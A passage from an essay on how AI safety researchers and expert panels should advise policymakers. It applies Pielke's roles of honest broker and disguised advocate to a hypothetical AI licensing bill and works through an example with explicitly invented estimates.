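The IPCC's experience suggests that experts who map policy options can make the problem of selection worse. Mahony describes criticism of climate scenarios that relied heavily on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon underground, which nobody had shown would work on the necessary scale. The IPCC did not recommend the method, but since 2015 it has appeared more and more in national plans. Two of the critics, Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, say the IPCC became a "corridor-maker", because the paths it included came to look like the only ones available. A map of AI policy with three columns could likewise make a fourth policy look unavailable.

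Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognise the danger and want policymakers and other interested groups to help choose the paths, which should reflect opposing political views. This would help, but whoever invites the groups would still have a good deal of influence over the choice. AI companies could also afford to send staff to every meeting, unlike the people abroad whom a project might endanger.

Another difficulty is that most of the 72 estimates would be guesses, because, according to the UN panel, there is little evidence about how well existing AI rules work in practice. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think rough estimates are better than none, which is true if readers remember how rough they are. But ministers may treat a figure in a table as a finding.

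There is also a political reason for the stricter rule. The UN panel includes members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They can probably agree on how quickly models are improving, but would find it much harder to agree on a fair description of a US-led AGI project, even without ranking it. Many developing countries might also object, as they did to the early IPCC, if experts from the countries that build AI chose the options for everyone else.

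A standing panel that needs the trust of nearly every government therefore has good reason to keep the stricter rule, provided it follows the rule more carefully than the UN panel did in July. Other groups could draw the maps, preferably several groups with different funders and political views, so that one could include a policy another had left out. The UN panel could help them without recommending anything. It is planning short briefs between its main reports and has suggested one on how well AI governance measures work, which is evidence the mapmakers would need.

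## Where AI safety researchers should stand when they advise

The UN panel can leave recommendations to other people, but a single researcher often has to answer a direct question. In December 2026, US Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A legislator voting on the bill might ask an AI safety researcher whether to support it.

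### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the science policy scholar Roger Pielke described four ways an expert can respond to a request for advice. He illustrated them with the example of a visitor asking where to have dinner, which a critical review in American Scientist (2008) retells.

| Role | What the expert does | Answer to the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without regard to its use in policy | Explains what a healthy diet contains |
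| Science arbiter | Answers the factual questions that a decision-maker asks | Answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge |
| Issue advocate | Narrows the choice, often to one option | Steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Clarifies or widens the range of options | Gives information about all the restaurants |

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, since funders expect research to be relevant to something. He compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people what they could do rather than what they should do. But a travel website has to decide which flights to list first, and honest brokers face a similar difficulty.

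Pielke thinks the right role depends on whether people agree about the result they want and how uncertain the facts are. His standard cases are a tornado and abortion. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007) describes people in a tornado's path who can hide in the basement, which is fairly safe, or try to reach a shelter, which is completely safe unless the tornado catches them on the way. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast of when the tornado will arrive nearly settles which option to choose. A community deciding whether to allow abortion disagrees about the result it wants, so a forecast wouldn't settle the question.

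When people share values and the facts are fairly certain, an expert can act as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. Otherwise, Pielke thinks the expert has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. The epidemiologist David Fisman applied this rule to COVID-19 at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 and concluded that only those last two roles were open to scientists in a pandemic.

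By the same rule, a researcher should act as an honest broker on the MONITOR Act, since people disagree about both what approval would achieve and how much delay is tolerable. But the legislator may also ask smaller questions, such as how long it takes to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The researcher can answer that one as a science arbiter and remain an honest broker on the bill, as long as the legislator can tell when the role changes.

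The reviewer in American Scientist objected that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as people learn more, and that experts sometimes help most by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock Commission's 1984 report led to a ban on experimenting on embryos after 14 days, a compromise many people could accept in a bitter dispute. The example is good, but a public commission that argues its way to a compromise is quite different from a scientist on the phone who mentions only one option.

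Pielke thinks individuals find honest brokering very hard because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. An expert on testing AI models may know little about how a licensing office behaves after ten years, and should probably tell the legislator so. Pielke adds that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for example when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

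### The disguised advocate

Pielke's fifth category is the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy as if the evidence required it while claiming only to report the science. For example, a researcher might tell a legislator, "Our tests show that Congress must require approval before release." Tests can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but the claim that Congress must require approval also depends on a judgement about how much delay and expense is worth accepting to prevent them.

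Advocacy disguised as neutral analysis does more damage than open advocacy because it hides the premise that people might want to dispute. Opponents of the policy then attack the tests, since the researcher has given them nothing else to attack. Pielke calls disguised advocacy the fastest route to politicising science. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the IPCC of it.

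Disguised advocates need not be dishonest, since someone may care so much about a goal that they stop seeing it as a premise. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* (Bienzeisler, 2025) provides some evidence about how common the problem is. Bienzeisler surveyed 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published on COVID-19. He showed each one of three findings, which differed on points such as whether the virus had become endemic, and asked how important it was to communicate the related policy advice. If scientists select advice to suit their politics, they should be keener to publicise findings that favour the policies they prefer, but overwhelmingly they were not.

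This is reassuring, but only 6% of the Americans and 9% of the Germans Bienzeisler approached took part, and they were reacting to an invented project in a questionnaire. He also found that American scientists who saw themselves as issue advocates were particularly likely to want science to direct policy-making. People who think science can direct policy may not notice when they add their own value judgements.

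### What people send to American regulators

Tran and colleagues studied how people present evidence about AI in public comments to US agencies. They collected 40 dockets, the files in which an agency gathers responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They discarded very short comments and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

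Comments from universities cited 2.40 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses, and those from civil society organisations cited 2.32 times as many. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the cited preprints had passed peer review.

Using Pielke's roles, Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups, which cited every kind of source more often, as acting like honest brokers, and businesses as issue advocates. The data can't support this, because an honest broker sets out several options and, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the data don't show which options a comment endorsed. A campaign group could cite sixty sources in favour of one bill, and a company could describe four bills fairly without citing any.

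The findings about self-citation are more useful for judging advice. About 55% of citations to a commenter's own organisation came from 38 of the 779 commenters, who were spread across several sectors. An agency that receives a long list of references should therefore check how many come from the organisation that sent it. To find the honest brokers, someone would have to read the comments and note which options each one mentions and whether it gives the drawbacks of the one it prefers.

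### Reporting findings only

Some researchers think they should only tell legislators what they know about AI systems. Like Dahl's nuclear strategists, they have no special standing to decide how much risk the public should accept. People of every party can use their findings, but scientists can lose trust by taking sides, as happened after *Nature* endorsed a presidential candidate. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to establish what scientists agree about.

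Critics reply that this leaves the legislator's question unanswered. The sociologist Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, argues that experts differ from research scientists because clients want their guidance on what to do. If the researcher won't give any, the legislator will get it from somebody else, perhaps a lobbyist who knows less and cares less about accuracy. A defender can answer that legislators have staff to turn findings into policy, though few offices have anyone who understands AI testing.

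A more serious objection is that neutrality favours the status quo. If every researcher reports only that models sometimes fail safety tests, the law stays as it is, and the people who benefit from it never have to defend it. The researchers aren't endorsing the present law, just as a doctor who describes two treatments isn't endorsing doing nothing. But they can reduce this effect by treating the present law as one of the options and estimating its consequences as carefully as those of the alternatives.

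AI safety researchers advising on the MONITOR Act would first have to decide what the present arrangement is. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks agencies to let developers volunteer their models for government testing, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Officials can also use export controls, which halted access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* An adviser who compares the MONITOR Act with "the current voluntary system" will make it look like a bigger change than one who compares it with "the current informal approvals".

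Reporting only findings suits standing bodies such as the UN panel, and questions such as how long a test takes. It works less well when a legislator directly asks a researcher about a bill the researcher has thought hard about.

### Giving conditional recommendations

Conditional recommendations go further than findings but still leave the value judgements to the legislator. The same advice can serve both a senator who fears catastrophe and one who fears that regulation will protect large companies. Advisers can use Li's informed neutrality to choose which values to include, namely those that matter in reasonable ethical views.

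Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, have built a tool that helps with part of this work. It scores an AI bill on how strongly it pursues each of five goals:

- safety and security
- national security
- civil and human rights
- antitrust
- industrial policy

Carvão and colleagues' tool scores bills without giving a verdict on them. They developed the scoring rules from experts' views and computer analysis of policy texts, and publish the rules so that users can decide whether they share the priorities behind them. A legislator facing hundreds of bills could use the tool to quickly find those that emphasise, say, workforce training over cybersecurity.

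They argue that policy analysis cannot be value-neutral, because analysts always choose what to measure, how to weigh it and how to present it. Their own tool illustrates this, since it has no score for environmental concerns or intellectual property, though they mention both as goals that a policy might have. A senator worried about data centres' electricity use would learn nothing about it from the tool's five scores.

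The scores also measure what a bill emphasises, and Carvão and colleagues say the scores do not assess whether the bill would work. A bill could score highly on safety because it discusses safety at length, yet give the regulator too few staff to enforce it. An adviser could use the tool to decide which bills to compare, but would still have to estimate what each bill would do.

4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* presents the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" as an alternative to the adviser who tries to look neutral. The thoughtful partisan admits that all analysis serves some constituency, but tries to help solve a shared problem rather than narrow the public's choice. This is an attractive description of how people with commitments can behave well. But researchers still have reason to aim for neutrality, because analysis can be more or less partisan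 even if none of it is perfectly neutral. For example, a reader who disagrees with Carvão and colleagues' weights can change them, but can't do the same with an adviser's unexplained "yes".

Conditional advice is hard to give in practice because listeners drop the condition. A researcher says, "If you think a biological attack is worse than years of delay, require approval," and is then cited in a press release as a leading scientist who backs approval. Advisers can guard against this by putting the opposite condition in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes only half of it is plainly cutting it. They also have to limit the number of conditions, since covering three value positions that legislators actually hold is more useful than covering fifteen that a philosopher might hold.

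### Arguing openly for a policy

Researchers are also citizens, and Pielke (2007) writes that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". An open advocate states their values and argues from them. For example, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) reviews the normative frameworks that governments already use for AI, then recommends its own, "power-sharing liberalism", which calls for political equality and institutions that include everyone. The paper derives a set of tasks for government from this framework, so readers who reject it know which recommendations to question.

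Declaring values doesn't tell readers what an author left out, so advocates should also include the facts that hurt their case. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) argues openly for more technical research and expertise in government. It also warns that governments lack many of the tools their rules rely on, and that badly designed approval requirements could fail to make products safe while favouring large companies. A supporter of the MONITOR Act who repeated that warning and answered it would be more persuasive than one who ignored it.

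Many AI safety researchers feel they have no time for restraint. Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether climate scientists who think inaction endangers society have a moral duty to promote the policies that seem to follow from their findings. The question is more pressing for people who think AI might soon kill everyone. These include the heads of AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as seeing a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly".

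Urgency affects whether researchers should speak out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking out for a good bill raises its chance of passing by 2 percentage points, but makes people trust the researcher less and so lowers the chance of one similar bill passing in each later year by 0.5 points. If all the bills matter equally, speaking out is worthwhile only if fewer than four of those later years remain. Someone who expects the decisive moment within two years should therefore campaign, while someone who expects it in twenty should protect their reputation.

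Urgency doesn't justify leaving out the value premise, since adding a sentence takes almost no time. Both sides can also claim urgency. Someone who expects AI to cure fatal diseases can say that every month of delay means more deaths, and can feel just as strongly that there is no time for balance. A researcher who thinks the danger is great can always warn people about it, and the warning is an empirical claim.

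One of the best-known pieces of open advocacy in this field separates questions of fact from questions of authority fairly well. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Whether scientists agree is a factual question that a survey could largely settle. The requirement of public support is democratic, so scientists could not authorise superintelligence by themselves even if they were unanimous.

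Some value judgements remain. Scientists who agree that the risk is 1% may disagree about whether that is "safe". The signatories chose a ban as the default in the meantime, without requiring a scientific consensus or a public vote before imposing it. People who think wrongly allowing superintelligence would be far worse than wrongly forbidding it can defend this choice with the threshold formula for inductive risk, but those who think the two mistakes are about equally bad have no reason to accept it. The signatories also did not specify which public has to agree.

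Other advocates ask for more options. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Someone who would never want to use such tools could still oppose paying for them, but developing them would give a later government more choices.

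### Dividing research from campaigning

A field can also give research and campaigning to different people or organisations. Pielke thinks a good system needs all the roles he describes to be filled well, and specialists may fill them better. A campaigner can then concentrate on winning votes, and a researcher can publish an inconvenient result without damaging a campaign.

Yoshua Bengio tries to keep analysis and advocacy in separate documents. He leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no recommendations, and argues for policies in his own name, including by signing the superintelligence statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed the statement. The report lists both as senior advisers, along with Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe.

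A minister who rejects the superintelligence statement can still use the report's figures and check them against its sources. The minister may still suspect that the opinions of the chair, Bengio, affected which risks got the most space, and his stating them openly doesn't rule that out. But a chair who kept quiet would have the same opinions, and ministers would know less about which biases to look for. The experiments don't settle how much trust a chair loses by campaigning, because signing a petition falls somewhere between a scientist posting about his own subject and a journal endorsing a candidate.

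Formally separate organisations may not be independent. If one donor pays for a research institute and a campaign for the MONITOR Act, the institute's staff will know which results the donor hopes for. Campaigners also choose which of the institute's findings to quote. The institute can help by publishing its questions and methods before it has results, finding other funders, and refusing to show drafts to the campaign before everyone else sees them.

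### Researchers employed by AI companies

Researchers at AI companies know things about the models that outsiders can't, so legislators have good reason to consult them. But their employers have policies to promote. Anthropic, for example, has been circulating a draft bill. Under the draft, according to The News International, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage, and only with a federal judge's approval. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The MONITOR Act would instead put the burden on the developer, who would need permission first. An Anthropic spokesperson made a value judgement in telling Politico that the company's proposals were "sensible" (repeated in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths or*).

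Listeners can't assume that a company's researchers will oppose strict rules. Reuel and colleagues point out that approval requirements may protect large companies from smaller rivals, so a researcher at a large company who supports them could be acting for or against the employer's interest. The 1,300 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are ambiguous for the same reason. The signatories included chief executives, so most employees probably risked little by signing. A company may also welcome a slowdown that binds its competitors. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Schiff's related argument that companies which put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain.

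Employees may also fear for their jobs. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but colleagues who believe it may become more careful about what they tell legislators and leave things out.

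A company researcher who advises a legislator should disclose their job title, whether they own shares in the company, whether their employer reviewed the advice, and whether they could have given the opposite advice and kept their job. If they would have lost their job for giving the opposite advice, they can still usefully report test results that others can check, but the legislator should give little weight to their recommendation.

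### One bill, four kinds of advice

Suppose the legislator is choosing among three policies. Congress could leave government testing voluntary. It could require a 30-day government review and let the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline, which resembles a bill Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026. Or it could require approval with no time limit, a strict version of what the MONITOR Act proposes. The estimates below are invented.

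| Policy | Dangerous releases per 1,000 models | Delay per model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 20 | None |
| Review with a deadline | 10 | 30 days |
| Approval with no time limit | 8 | 60 days |

In the advice that follows, an *effect* is a claim about what a policy would do or what would happen, a *criterion* fixes what counts or how much it counts, and a *verdict* tells the legislator what to choose. A researcher who reports findings only might write:

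| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "By a dangerous model I mean one that could help a novice make a biological weapon." | Criterion |
| "With voluntary testing, developers would release about 20 dangerous models in every 1,000." | Effect |
| "A review with a deadline would cut that to about 10 and delay each model by 30 days." | Effect |
| "Approval with no time limit would cut it to about 8 and delay each model by 60 days." | Effect |

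Even this version contains a criterion, because the researcher had to decide which danger to count. A legislator who cares more about cyberattacks would need different figures.

To turn the findings into conditional advice, the researcher works out what each policy costs in delay. Over 1,000 models, the review prevents 10 dangerous releases and causes 30,000 days of delay, or 3,000 days for each release prevented. Moving from the review to approval prevents only 2 more and causes another 30,000 days of delay, or 15,000 days each. The researcher keeps the four sentences above and adds:

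| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "Decide how many days of delay, added up over all models, you would accept to prevent one dangerous release." | Criterion |
| "If your answer is below 3,000, keep testing voluntary." | Verdict |
| "If it is between 3,000 and 15,000, require the review with a deadline." | Verdict |
| "If it is above 15,000, require approval." | Verdict |

Real estimates would have wide ranges, and the thresholds would vary with them. If approval cut dangerous releases to 5 rather than 8, the upper threshold would fall from 15,000 days to 6,000, so the researcher should give the legislator both figures.

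A researcher who argues openly could keep the same four findings and continue:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "An attack with a biological weapon could kill millions of people." | Effect |
| "I would accept 20,000 days of delay to prevent one dangerous release." | Criterion |
| "You should vote for approval with no time limit." | Verdict |
| "If you would accept only 10,000 days, you should vote for the review instead." | Verdict |

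The legislator can reject the figure of 20,000 and still use everything else. An individual researcher who has a view, and whom the legislator listens to, therefore loses little usefulness by stating it, provided the last sentence stays in. The remaining harm is to the researcher's reputation among people who dislike the verdict.

If the field divides the work, a research institute publishes the four findings, and a campaign group with different funders sends the legislator a leaflet:

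| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "Approval would prevent 12 dangerous releases in every 1,000." | Effect |
| "Preventing a biological attack matters more than releasing models two months sooner." | Criterion |
| "Congress should require approval." | Verdict |

The leaflet clearly separates findings from value judgements, and the effect it reports matches the institute's figures, but it leaves out the review. Compared with voluntary testing alone, approval adds 60,000 days and prevents 12 releases, or 5,000 days per prevented release. A legislator willing to accept 8,000 days per prevented release would therefore support approval after reading the leaflet. After reading the institute's findings, the same legislator should prefer the review, because approval prevents only two more releases than the review and adds 15,000 days for each. Dividing the work helps only if the institute's findings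 reach the people who get the leaflets.

A researcher who disguises advocacy as analysis would write only, "The evidence shows that Congress must require approval." That sentence presents a recommendation as an empirical finding and omits the criterion the researcher used to weigh delay against safety. A legislator can uncover that criterion by asking how many days of delay the researcher would accept to prevent one dangerous release.
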